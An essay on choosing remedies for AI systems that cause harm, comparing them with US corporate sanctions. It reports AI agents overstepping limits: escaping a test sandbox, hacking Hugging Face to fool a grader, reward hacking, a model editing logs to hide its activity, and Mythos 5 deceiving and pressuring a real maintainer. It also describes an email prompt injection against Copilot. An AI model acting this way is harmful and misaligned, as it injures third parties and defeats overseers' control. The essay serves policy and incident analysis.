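# Choosing a remedy for an AI system that has caused serious harm: what corporate sanctions teach

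## How companies are sanctioned and what the AI counterparts are

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks by itself with software tools such as a web browser or a command line. Suppose a logistics firm's agent is reconciling stock records one night when it logs into a supplier's database and deletes several months of orders. By the next evening, the company that trained the model must decide whether the agent keeps running, both at this firm and at the thousands of other businesses that use it. Nobody yet knows the cause. The company could restore last month's version, which may or may not have the same fault. It could remove the agent's ability to delete records, which would stop this particular harm but also disrupt much useful work. It could leave the agent running with an outsider monitoring it, or it could shut the agent down permanently.

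Courts, prosecutors and regulators have long made similar decisions about companies. A company can do harm that no one person in it chose, in ways outsiders struggle to see, and many blameless people depend on it staying in business. The measures below come from US federal practice.

### The corporate measures

A US company is criminally liable for almost any crime that an employee commits on the job. Arlen and Kahan, in *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Non-Prosecution*, point out that this holds even if the employee was junior and acted against instructions, and even if the company did all it reasonably could to prevent the crime. Deciding what to do with a guilty firm is therefore often harder than deciding whether it is guilty.

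The simplest sanction is a fine, which a court sets after conviction. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), the chapter of the federal sentencing guidelines that deals with companies, the court usually starts from the greatest of three amounts: the company's gain, the victims' loss, or a figure in a table. It then applies a multiplier for culpability. Management's involvement in the crime, a bad record, the violation of an earlier order and obstruction of justice all raise the multiplier. Cooperation lowers it, as does an effective compliance program, meaning internal rules and checks that prevent and detect crime. In fiscal year 2025, only one of the 36 organizations whose fines fell under these rules had an effective program, according to the Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*. Across all cases, the median fine was $500,000, but a few very large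 fines raised the average to about $38 million. Companies may also have to repay victims through restitution, which the Commission does not count as punishment and which a company's money goes toward before the fine.

Many large companies avoid sentencing by settling first. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company meets set conditions; in a non-prosecution agreement, they file none. The company typically pays, helps to investigate its own employees and accepts new duties, such as redesigning its compliance program or adding a board member. Arlen and Kahan stress that these duties are unusual because prosecutors write them after the offence, for one firm, and can seek sanctions if the firm neglects them, even if it commits no new crime. Prosecutors also usually decide whether a company has breached its agreement. Garrett (2007), in *Structural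 Reform Prosecution*, compiled the terms of 35 agreements from January 2003 to January 2007 and found that 29 allowed the Justice Department to end the deal on its own authority and then prosecute.

Many agreements include a monitorship, in which an independent outsider checks the company's compliance at the company's expense and reports to the authorities. Galeotti's *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2025) sets out how the Justice Department's Criminal Division chooses a monitor. The company proposes three to five candidates and names its favourite, prosecutors interview them, and a standing committee reviews the prosecutors' choice. Candidates must have had no recent ties to the company, and the company must promise not to employ the monitor for two years afterwards. The Division caps the hourly rate and approves the budget. A monitor cannot punish anyone,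 but reports misconduct to prosecutors, who decide what to do. Monitors can still have influence. At the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, the monitor recommended that the board dismiss the chief executive over a matter unrelated to the original charges. Whether monitors generally change how firms behave is a separate, empirical question.

Organizational probation is the court's version of supervision: a sentence that places a convicted company under the court's conditions for a fixed term. For a felony the term runs from one to five years. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's rules, a court must order probation in any of these circumstances:

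- The court needs it to secure restitution, enforce a remedial order (such as a product recall or a clean-up) or see community service through.
- The company has not paid its penalty in full, and restrictions are necessary to protect its ability to pay.
- The company has 50 or more employees, or a legal duty to run an effective compliance program, and has no such program.
- The company, or a senior manager who took part, committed similar misconduct in the previous five years, and some of the new offence came after a court had ruled on the old one.
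- Probation is necessary to bring about internal changes that make future crime less likely.
- The sentence includes no fine.
- Probation is necessary for some other purpose of sentencing.

Courts are not bound by the guidelines, which have been advisory since a Supreme Court ruling in 2005, but a separate statute requires probation where there is no fine. These are the rules of November 2025; the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) took effect a year later. Probation always requires the company not to commit another crime. The court can also require it to submit regular reports and to allow questioning of its staff and unannounced inspections of its books. If the company breaks a condition, the court can lengthen the term, tighten the conditions, or revoke probation and resentence it. After repeated violations, the court can appoint a master or trustee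 to make sure the company obeys.

Courts often use probation, but mostly for small firms. Of the 110 organizations in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's figures for fiscal 2025, 76% received probation, while 66% had fewer than 50 employees and only 7% were publicly traded. The figures exclude deferred and non-prosecution agreements, which prosecutors use in most cases against large public companies. A leading AI developer would probably receive one of these agreements too.

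Some sanctions restrict what a company may do. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG agreed with prosecutors to shut its entire private tax practice. A court can limit a company's business as a condition of probation, but only if the limits relate to the offence or the company's history and go no further than the purpose of the sentence requires. A regulator can withdraw a licence. A company that ignores such a limit breaches its agreement or probation, or trades unlawfully.

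Debarment shuts a company out of government contracts. The company has little to breach, because agencies simply stop buying from it. An agency official decides whether to debar, and need not do so even when there is a valid ground, according to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.406-1 General* (2026). The period should generally not exceed three years, according to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.406-4 Period of debarment* (2026). The regulation allows the official to extend the period, or to shorten it for reasons that include a genuine change of ownership or management.

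Dissolution ends the company, so it gets no second chance and there is no later breach to deal with. In many states the attorney general can ask a court to dissolve a company that has abused its powers. A federal fine can have much the same effect. If an organization operated primarily for a criminal purpose or by criminal means, the U.S. Sentencing Commission tells judges to set the fine high enough to take all its assets.

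### From convicting firms to reforming them

For decades federal prosecutors rarely charged large companies. They worried about what Garrett calls collateral consequences, the damage that an indictment does to employees, shareholders and customers who had no part in the crime. The case of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the failed energy company Enron, showed that this worry was justified. Andersen refused a deferred prosecution agreement because its terms gave the Justice Department so much power, and went to trial. Its conviction automatically barred it from working for public companies, and the firm collapsed before the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005.

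In January 2003 Larry Thompson, then Deputy Attorney General, told prosecutors to weigh, among other things, a company's compliance program, its cooperation and the collateral consequences before charging it. Garrett found no more than two deferred or non-prosecution agreements in any earlier year, but four in 2003, eight in 2004, ten in 2005 and thirteen in 2006. He calls this new practice structural reform prosecution, in which the prosecutor uses the threat of a criminal case to make an organization change how it runs. Of these 35 agreements, 24 ordered a compliance program, and in nearly all the rest the company already had one or had agreed to one elsewhere. Twenty-one required a monitor. The companies paid about $4.95 billion in total, of which at most 14% was punitive fines and the rest was restitution and other civil payments.

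Judges had little say in these agreements. No court had rejected one, and no monitor reported to a court. Some terms had no visible link to the offence. For example, federal prosecutors required the New York Racing Association to install slot machines at its tracks because state officials wanted the revenue for schools. Garrett treats such cases as signs of overreach, though perhaps not abuse, in a practice that otherwise focused fairly closely on compliance.

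US policy has since become less favourable to monitors. In May 2025 Galeotti told prosecutors to impose one only where the benefit outweighs the expense and the interference with lawful business, and to consider first whether a regulator could do the job. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice adopted a single policy for all its criminal cases except antitrust. Its announcement, *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*, explains that prosecutors will decline to charge a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates and repairs the damage, unless certain aggravating circumstances apply. Such companies will not get a monitor either, according to the law firm Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, a briefing by the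 law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that a company that narrowly misses the terms can generally expect a non-prosecution agreement of under three years, with no monitor and 50 to 75% off the bottom of the fine range.

Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, prosecutors assess a company's compliance program both as it stood at the time of the offence and as it stands when they decide on charges. A firm can therefore improve its position by fixing its problems before that decision.

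### The four AI remedies

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The developer is the company that trains the model and controls its weights. The deployer is the company or person that puts the model to use, which in the opening case is the logistics firm. The AI system is the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards. The fault may lie in any of these parts, and the deployer can change some of them without the developer.

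Rollback replaces the current version of a system with an earlier one. Capability restriction removes or limits a system's functions, permissions, uses or users while it stays in service, for example by withdrawing an agent's power to delete records. Supervised operation lets a system stay in service only if an outside party monitors it and can report or intervene. Retirement permanently ends a model's service, whether the developer stores the weights or deletes them.

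| AI remedy | Nearest corporate measure | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Almost none; a change of management comes closest | Poor. A developer that kept the old version can restore it exactly. No company can go back to the staff, habits and knowledge it had last year. |
| Capability restriction | Limits on business; debarment, where the limit is on customers | Fairly good. The developer can build the limit into software, whereas a company's staff have to obey it. |
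| Supervised operation | Monitorship; organizational probation | Partial. A monitor samples records and interviews people, while an AI system's supervisor may be able to log every action. But a monitor works on managers who have jobs and reputations to lose. |
| Retirement | Dissolution | Partial. Both end the activity, but a developer can bring stored weights back into service, and copies may exist elsewhere. |
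| None | Fine; restitution | No match. An AI system has no money, so the developer or the deployer has to pay. |

We can learn something from corporate sanctions about supervising, limiting and even closing an offender, but almost nothing about restoring an earlier version of one. Rollback is a poor match for any corporate sanction, so evidence for it has to come from engineering.

### What a sanction is for

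People who agree on the facts of a case can still want different remedies, because a sanction can serve several purposes. One is to compensate the victims. A court can order a company to make restitution, and if it can estimate the future harm, it can also make the company set up a trust fund to cover that harm. The supplier in the opening case can be compensated without switching the agent off, and would still have a claim if the agent were switched off, because that would not restore the lost orders.

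Deterrence aims to prevent future offences, by this firm and others, by making them not worth committing. Arlen and Kahan argue that for large public companies the main point of criminal liability is to get firms to police their own staff. They think the best way to do this is usually to penalise firms that both offended and neglected that policing. Most monitorships and much probation aim at reform, which means changing the offender so that it is less likely to offend again. Arlen and Kahan think prosecutors impose reforms too readily, and that they make sense only where top managers gain personally from wrongdoing or lax policing, since such managers will not respond properly to penalties that fall on the firm. A company whose managers promptly investigated and reported the problem probably does not fit that description. Applied to AI, the argument would favour an outside supervisor for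 a developer that knew of the fault and kept quiet, and would make one much harder to justify for a developer that reported it the same day. It is less helpful when the developer cannot find the fault despite sincere efforts.

Prevention by disabling removes the means of doing harm without changing the offender's character. Debarment, limits on business and, at the extreme, dissolution all do this. Public condemnation declares that the conduct was wrong. A conviction does that by itself, and a court can also make a company advertise its crime and punishment at its own expense. Deferred prosecution gives up much of this condemnation, which is why the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whom Garrett quotes, called the failure to convict companies "shocking".

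The purposes can conflict. Andersen's conviction condemned the firm but also ruined people who had done nothing wrong. A court must reduce a fine that would leave the company unable to repay its victims. Purpose also affects when a measure should end. The Federal Acquisition Regulation permits debarment only for the government's protection and "not for purposes of punishment". It makes sense, then, that new management can shorten a debarment, because the danger may have passed. That would not be a reason to shorten a punishment. The decision due by evening in the opening case is also protective, because it concerns what the agent might do overnight. The developer can make it before anyone has settled who was at fault, who should pay, or whether punishing an AI system could ever make sense.

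## Should the remedy act on the AI system or on the company behind it?

In 2015 the Swiss police seized a shopping program called Random Darknet Shopper. Its creators had given it $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online marketplace, and a gallery displayed whatever arrived, including Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police later returned the program and all its purchases except the Ecstasy. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) use this case to introduce a harder one, in which nobody could have foreseen such purchases and no human was to blame for them.

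The seizure ended the shopping, and it would have done so whether or not a program can be guilty of anything. Some of the disagreement over whom or what to sanction comes from confusing stopping a system with holding it guilty.

### Ordering, "reeducating" and shutting down a machine

Lawyers call whatever a court gives the winning side a remedy: money, an order to do or stop something, sometimes a punishment. Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, argue that many of these rely on human motives. People fear prison and hate handing over their profits. A machine has no such feelings, so a penalty influences it only if somebody has written the penalty into whatever the machine maximises. (Their "robots" include pure software, such as programs that advise parole boards.)

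A programmer can write a legal prohibition into an AI system as a flat rule, such as never entering a junction when the light is red, which works like a court's injunction. Or the programmer can assign a penalty to entering the junction, which the machine weighs against the benefit. The penalty then has to be the right size. In the standard economic theory of deterrence, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty should equal the harm, so if courts catch one offence in ten, the penalty must be ten times the harm. Lemley and Casey think machines can do this calculation far better than people. But somebody has to estimate the harm and the chance of detection and enter them, and no fine will deter a machine whose code takes no account of money.

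Flat rules look simpler, and a machine should follow them every time, which a court can't count on a company's staff to do. But a machine needs every exception written out, while people read exceptions into rules themselves. A driver who knows never to cross a double yellow line will still swerve across it to avoid hitting a child. The company that receives the order may also be unable to carry it out. An owner usually cannot alter the software, and even a developer may be unable to make a system unlearn something it picked up in training. Even an order that works can cause other harm. If a court orders a company to make its program for predicting reoffending ignore gender, the program will overstate the risk that women will reoffend, because men reoffend more often.

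That account dates from 2019, and today's AI agents have partly reversed it. An agent built on a language model can read an order in plain English and will often supply the obvious exceptions itself, but it is no longer certain to comply. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that leading models routinely try to cheat. If any limits are now as reliable as Lemley and Casey had in mind, they are those in the software around the model. For example, withholding the password to the supplier's database would be more reliable than telling the agent not to delete the supplier's orders.

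Lemley and Casey use "reeducating" robots to mean ordering changes to a system's code or training. They advise courts to specify a result, leave the method to the company and allow time for testing, since rushed code tends to be bad. The result must be specific because US courts cannot simply order a defendant to obey the law. An order might, for example, require a car to stop when the chance of a pedestrian entering the junction exceeds 0.2%. Unlike most orders about products, such orders can reach machines already sold, through a software update. But when courts tried to reform prisons and school districts by injunction, they often had to make their orders more and more detailed, and they appointed special masters to oversee the results.

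The "robot death penalty" is a shutdown. Lemley and Casey would reserve it for a machine whose unjustified harm nobody can stop, either because nobody understands how the machine works or because the harm is inseparable from its programming. They want strong evidence that the machine does more harm than good and that no milder measure would solve the problem. The shutdown would have to cover every machine running the same code, since switching off only the one that did the damage would be mere revenge. In the opening case, that means shutting down the agent at thousands of businesses as well as at the logistics firm. The name is a little misleading, since a shutdown can be reversed as long as a copy survives.

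A person has to carry out each of these measures. Lemley and Casey point out that ordering a robot to do something means ordering someone to change its code. So the choice between acting on the system and acting on the company is partly a false one, because a court can change what a system does only by giving some person or company a duty.

### The case for punishing the AI system

Some scholars would go further and convict the system itself. Gabriel Hallevy, whom Abbott and Sarch call perhaps the best-known defender of the idea, argues that any entity that meets all the requirements of an offence can be criminally liable for it. Companies can already be held criminally liable, and he sees no substantive legal difference between a company and an AI. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) quotes him asking, "What else is needed?" Hallevy also looks for a counterpart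 to each human sentence, such as deletion in place of the death penalty and work for the public good in place of community service.

These counterparts resemble criminal sentences but lose much of their purpose. Community service takes away a person's free time and perhaps some pride. As far as anyone knows, an AI system that spends a month sorting hospital records loses nothing, while its owner loses a month's income. Deletion does prevent further harm, but it may be no more a punishment than deleting a faulty spreadsheet.

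Abbott and Sarch are more cautious, limiting the idea to what they call Hard AI Crime. This is conduct that would be criminal in a person, but where no human is culpable or the human contributions are too numerous, remote or trivial for the law to pursue. Suppose two expert programmers each write part of a car's software, and the parts interact in a way neither could reasonably have foreseen, making the car steer at people in striped shirts. Presumably neither programmer has committed a crime. Abbott and Sarch ask whether punishing the AI in such cases would do any good, whether it would violate a basic principle of criminal law, and whether something else would work better.

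They concede that the threat of punishment probably will not deter the AI systems that existed when they wrote. But destroying a system costs its owners and developers money, which gives them a reason to take more care. A conviction also shows victims that the state takes their injury seriously.

The main objection in principle to punishing an AI system is that it has no guilty mind. A company has no mind either, but courts treat an employee's mental state as the company's own under a rule called *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"). A court could likewise attribute a developer's intentions to an AI. Abbott and Sarch admit that this is little help in Hard AI Crime, where there may be no guilty human intention to attribute, and they suggest two alternatives. Legislators could create offences that need no guilty mind, which would often be unjust to a person but perhaps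 not to a thing without feelings. Or courts could define intention by what a system does. Under that definition, a self-driving car intends to hit a pedestrian if it monitors its surroundings and keeps adjusting its course to make the collision more likely.

Abbott and Sarch give similar answers to several other objections to punishing an AI. They argue that prosecutors could always trace the fault to a person only if the law made crimes of tiny lapses of attention, which would be intolerably intrusive. They accept that punishing an AI would hurt innocent owners and users, but fining a company also hurts innocent shareholders, and prison hurts a convict's children. They also say that it might count as punishment even if the machine cannot suffer, since a standard definition requires only consequences "normally considered unpleasant", and an AI might have interests in the thin sense in which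 a plant has them.

After making the case for convicting an AI, they reject it. An AI would need some kind of legal personality before a court could convict it, and they worry that AIs would then gradually gain rights, as companies did. Treating AIs as if they had minds could also erode public trust in criminal law. They would rather each AI system had a Responsible Person. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier by default, and otherwise the owner, the developer or the user, in that order. The Responsible Person, which could be a company, would commit a crime by negligently or recklessly failing to meet new legal duties, such as supervising the system. Victims could sue the same person, or claim from a fund like the one that compensates Americans for vaccine injuries.

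The concession about deterrence weakens the corporate analogy more than Abbott and Sarch acknowledge. When a fine on a company works, it works because the people in and behind the company don't want to pay it. There are no such people inside an AI system. If the purpose of destroying the system is to cost its developer money, a fine on the developer does this directly, and a court can choose the amount.

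### Making the company answer

Holding only the company responsible requires identifying what it did wrong, which can be difficult. Slabe illustrates this with an incident from July 2026. During an internal test with reduced safeguards, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from their closed test environment. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other firm while trying to cheat on the test. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that around 700 agents took part. A human who did the same would have committed a series of crimes, but US law holds a company responsible through the acts of its employees, and an AI is not an employee. Hugging Face did not sue either, and instead formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage.

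The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would close this gap by treating the AI, in effect, as an employee. As Slabe summarises the proposal, a company that controls an AI and benefits from what it does would answer for the AI's conduct as its own. Courts would infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. The proposal is attractive because legislatures would not have to create a new offence. All of existing corporate criminal law would apply, including the fines, probation and settlements that companies already face.

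Slabe calls this elegant but prefers a new offence of failing to prevent harm by AI. Prosecutors would have to prove two things:

- An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold in the statute. They would not have to show that the system knew or intended anything.
- The defendant developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment.

The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm or materially assisting or encouraging it. Slabe takes this structure from Britain's 2023 offence of failing to prevent fraud. That offence also requires the company to show that its procedures were reasonable, on the principle that the side with the evidence should produce it.

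Slabe prefers the new offence for three reasons. First, Diamantis's repair ignores safeguards, because it treats the AI's act as the company's however careful the company was. Second, the repair requires a guilty state of mind, and the pattern of conduct that would reveal one may be hard and expensive to prove. Third, prosecutors would have to fit the AI's behaviour to an existing crime, whereas under the new offence they would have to prove only the harm and its connection to the company's system. Slabe has some sympathy for making developers pay damages regardless of fault, but he would not convict them on that basis. He argues that convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction carries and could deter useful work.

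The point about safeguards seems the strongest. Arlen and Kahan argue that corporate liability should mainly push firms to police themselves, and a defence of reasonable precautions rewards firms that do. The defence does less to encourage a company to admit harm afterwards, because it depends on what the company did to prevent the harm.

Slabe is also rather optimistic that a responsible laboratory "would have little to worry about". There is no settled standard for reasonable precautions with an AI agent, and a company can have impressive procedures on paper that change little in practice. The offence as Slabe describes it would apply only to a system's developer, which leaves a gap. In the opening case, the logistics firm deployed an agent that another company had developed, so the offence would not cover the firm, even though it may have contributed to the harm by giving the agent access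 that it did not need.

### What a sanction can achieve against a model

Deterrence works only if the system can represent the penalty and changes its conduct because of it. A present-day language model can describe a threatened shutdown, but only experiments can show whether the threat would restrain it, especially when it expects nobody to notice. A system that did respond might also learn to hide its conduct, as some people do.

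Retraining a model with penalties differs from punishing it, because retraining alters the system directly. Lemley and Casey quote the philosopher Peter Asaro, who calls punishment "a clumsy, external way" of changing what an agent aims at. A developer that can change those aims directly has little need for punishment. In that sense a model can be reformed, provided the developer can show that the change carries over to situations outside the training.

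Disabling or restricting an AI system can work even if the system doesn't understand or care about the restriction. Compensation still has to come from the developer or the deployer.

Condemnation is the difficult case, because its audience is human and the machine's lack of feelings may not matter. In *Revenge against Robots*, Mulligan (2018) argues that people whom a robot has hurt may need to see the robot itself punished. Punishing a programmer may not give them satisfaction, meaning the restoration of their standing after the wrong. Some of the evidence in Mulligan's essay points the other way. One psychological study found that revenge satisfies when the offender suffers and also recognises why. A chatbot can produce an apology, but a victim may doubt that it recognises why it is being punished. Another study found that revenge can keep people thinking about an offender they might otherwise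 have forgotten. Mulligan also notes that a court's public finding can itself give satisfaction, and a court could make such a finding in a case against the company.

Research on whether the public wants AI punished is scarce. Ungless and colleagues reviewed it and report that people blame AI systems for harm, though typically less than they blame a human for the same act. In the most direct studies, by Lima and colleagues in 2020 and 2021, participants held AI systems moderately responsible and said they wanted to punish them. Yet they were largely unwilling to grant an AI assets or independence, which the researchers regarded as preconditions for punishment. Participants also doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deterrence, and thought it could only reform the system.

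People may behave more vengefully than they say. In a 2004 experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, participants found that a computer program had divided a shared fund unfairly. They gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would get less, and later recognised that money meant nothing to it.

Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law ignores such feelings. The warning is reasonable, but Lima's participants expected punishment to make the system behave better, and a developer can try to do that without a trial. On this evidence, public opinion only weakly supports convicting a machine, and gives more support to telling victims openly what the developer has done about the system that harmed them.

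### Dividing the work

Measures on the AI system can be used to prevent the harm from happening again, and measures on the company to give it a reason to take care and make it pay the people it has hurt. They also differ in speed, since the developer in the opening case can act on the system by the evening, whereas a prosecution or a lawsuit may take years.

Measures aimed at the AI system and measures aimed at the company cannot replace each other. If a court fines the developer but the agent keeps running unchanged, it may delete another supplier's orders the next night. A conviction can sometimes lead to both. Slabe notes that it can support orders to withdraw a model or withhold a capability, as well as probation for the company.

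Sanctioning the model alone is the more tempting mistake, because publicly retiring a misbehaving model looks decisive even if the company goes on training, testing and releasing models exactly as before. Ungless and colleagues discuss "agency laundering", in which companies use algorithms to distance themselves from outcomes they are responsible for. They think Air Canada attempted this over its chatbot, but the airline still had to answer for the chatbot's accuracy, just as it did for its website's.

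The aftermath of the July 2026 break-in shows that removing a model might fix little. Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and disclosed three intrusions it had previously missed. They came from test environments that a misunderstanding had left unsealed. Retiring the models involved would have left those environments unsealed for later models.

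## Stopping the harm and finding its cause

The developer in the opening case can stop the deletions without knowing why the agent made them. The developer will need to know soon afterwards, because a remedy that works for one cause can be useless for another. If the logistics firm's instructions led to the deletions, last month's model would probably do the same thing if given them.

### The first days

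The developer should halt the activity, preserve the evidence, warn the people affected, undo what damage it can, and then find out which part of the system failed.

The developer could stop the harm without switching the whole agent off by withdrawing its access to outside databases at every customer and leaving it to draft reports, as long as that cut is certain to hold. Ambiguous alarms are harder to handle. If staff need proof of danger before they stop a system, it will keep running while they look for the proof. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI adopted the opposite rule, according to its technical report on the incident. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. Pausing an agent that thousands of businesses rely on is more disruptive than pausing an internal test,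 so a developer has good reason to build narrower controls in advance.

The developer should preserve evidence before starting repairs, because repairs can destroy it. Restoring the supplier's database from a backup, for example, may overwrite the traces of what the agent did. The developer should save the logs, the agent's instructions, its list of permissions and the exact version of the model weights, since a slightly different version may behave differently. It should also keep the logs out of the agent's reach. Scientific American reported that in one incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, a model edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should protect their logging tools as carefully as any security-critical system.

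Warning victims promptly lets them limit the damage, for instance by changing passwords. Victims also hold evidence. OpenAI established that its agents were responsible for the break-in partly by comparing its information about stolen credentials with Hugging Face's.

The developer can then restore data, revoke passwords and delete any accounts the agent created, though it cannot recall private data that somebody has already copied. A partial clean-up is risky. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service.

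### Which part failed

An AI system can fail because of its model or because of something around the model, and each kind of failure suggests a different remedy.

| What failed | How it might look in the opening case | Remedy it points to |
|---|---|---|
| The model's learned tendencies | The agent removes whatever stands between it and a finished task, even against instructions | Retraining, or rollback to a version without the tendency; retirement if neither works |
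| Its instructions | The firm told it to clear every discrepancy and set no limits | Better instructions, and a test of whether the agent follows them |
| Its tools and permissions | It held a password that let it delete another company's records | Capability restriction |
| Missing safeguards | Nobody had to approve a mass deletion, and no alarm went off | Adding the safeguard, with supervised operation until it has proved itself |
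| The deployer's or a user's conduct | An employee switched off the approval step to save time | Limits on that customer or user; measures against the company |

Real incidents rarely fit one row. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper that draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation and healthcare, cites an attack on Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent as an example of how agents can cause harm. Security testers put malicious instructions in an email and used them to extract sensitive information without the user's knowledge. One could blame the model for following a stranger's instructions, or whoever gave it access to both the stranger's email and the sensitive information. Fixing either problem might have prevented the leak.

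When several faults were all necessary for the harm, the easiest to fix is usually a permission, and it is sensible to change it immediately. But the permission is not the only cause, and the developer still has to find out whether the model has a learned tendency to act harmfully. Such a tendency would be present wherever the model is used, including by customers who have granted other permissions, and a derivative model, one trained from the first model's weights or outputs, may inherit it.

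Searching old logs can help, because the incident that somebody noticed may not have been the first. Anthropic found the three intrusions it disclosed in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 transcripts. A wider search of 481 million transcripts confirmed a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face shows how a company can fix one cause of harm and leave another in place. It came from an internal test, not a public service. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had removed safeguards that its customers' versions have. Most of the agents' activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running in a test configuration. OpenAI's own timeline contains several warnings.

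| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents began leaving one another notes in a shared internal software store; some reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this, but the activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about agents probing the research network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
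| 4–6 July | The store crashed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Took the store offline, preserved its contents, revoked credentials and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resumed, and agents reached the internet again | Did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Did not detect it |
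| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A security tool raised another alarm | Stopped the test, connected it with the break-in and told Hugging Face |
| 21–25 July | | Disclosed the incident, locked away the research model's weights and stopped work on its derivative models |

On 5 July OpenAI rightly isolated the store, kept the evidence and cut off the agents' credentials. But it treated the problem as a software weakness. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents were organising through the store. The repair closed one route out but did not address why the agents were looking for one, and within about a day of the restart they had found another.

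OpenAI attributes those reasons to an unusual combination of unsolvable tasks, models trained to persist for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents in. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI also reviewed its training records and found that models had sometimes earned rewards for cheating or for breaking into parts of their environment. Both behaviors became more common as training went on. This suggests that the models learned the tendency in training, so a better-sealed test environment would contain it but not remove it.

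Missing safeguards also contributed to the harm. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software of its coding product, Codex, could cut models' propensity to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of the usual rate in testing. It also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These are the company's own figures. They are favourable to its public products but less reassuring about its internal use of models, where it had chosen to run without those protections.

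Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research made a separate inquiry, concentrating on the week of 7 to 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a somewhat different motive from OpenAI's account, in which the agents went looking for the solutions to their tasks. METR found that within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the codes that counted as proof of success. They wanted a way to convince the automatic grader that they had earned the codes honestly. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. The agents expected the grader to check their transcripts for cheating, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

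The right fix depends on which motive the agents had. If they wanted answers, keeping answer keys out of their reach would help a lot. If they wanted to fool a grader on tasks that had no honest solution, removing those tasks and no longer rewarding models in training for getting round the rules would help more. METR's reading seems better supported, since the agents already had the codes. But its researchers did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI's account of that matters most for deciding what to do about other models, and no one outside the company has checked it.

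Better security controls would have prevented this break-in. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt such controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### AISI's incident and its replays

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI too was measuring hacking ability, with some safety filters off, and it had deliberately given the models internet access. The worst conduct came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In one run it submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. iTnews' *Anthropic's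 Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code and that AISI has found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

AISI accepted part of the blame. It had set up the tasks wrongly, so that they had no apparent solution, and it had not told the models to avoid deceiving people. It told Cyber Daily that it had not been clear until then that models with alignment training needed such instructions. OpenAI had called the combination of circumstances in its own case rare, but AISI's case also involved an unsolvable task and reduced safeguards. Anyone investigating the opening case should therefore check whether the agent could have finished its job by permitted means, since the stock records may have been impossible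 to reconcile.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas" in the exercise. If it had simply been mistaken about who was real, better information might have been a sufficient remedy. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, using a replay test, which reruns a model through a reconstruction of the incident, often with details changed.

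During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The investigators produced such a summary for the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added facts to it, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator stood in for the internet, so nothing the model did had any real effect. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would hurt a real person and whether the task permitted it.

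Once the investigators had added about four facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it attacked anyway. Even with 16 added facts, it attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

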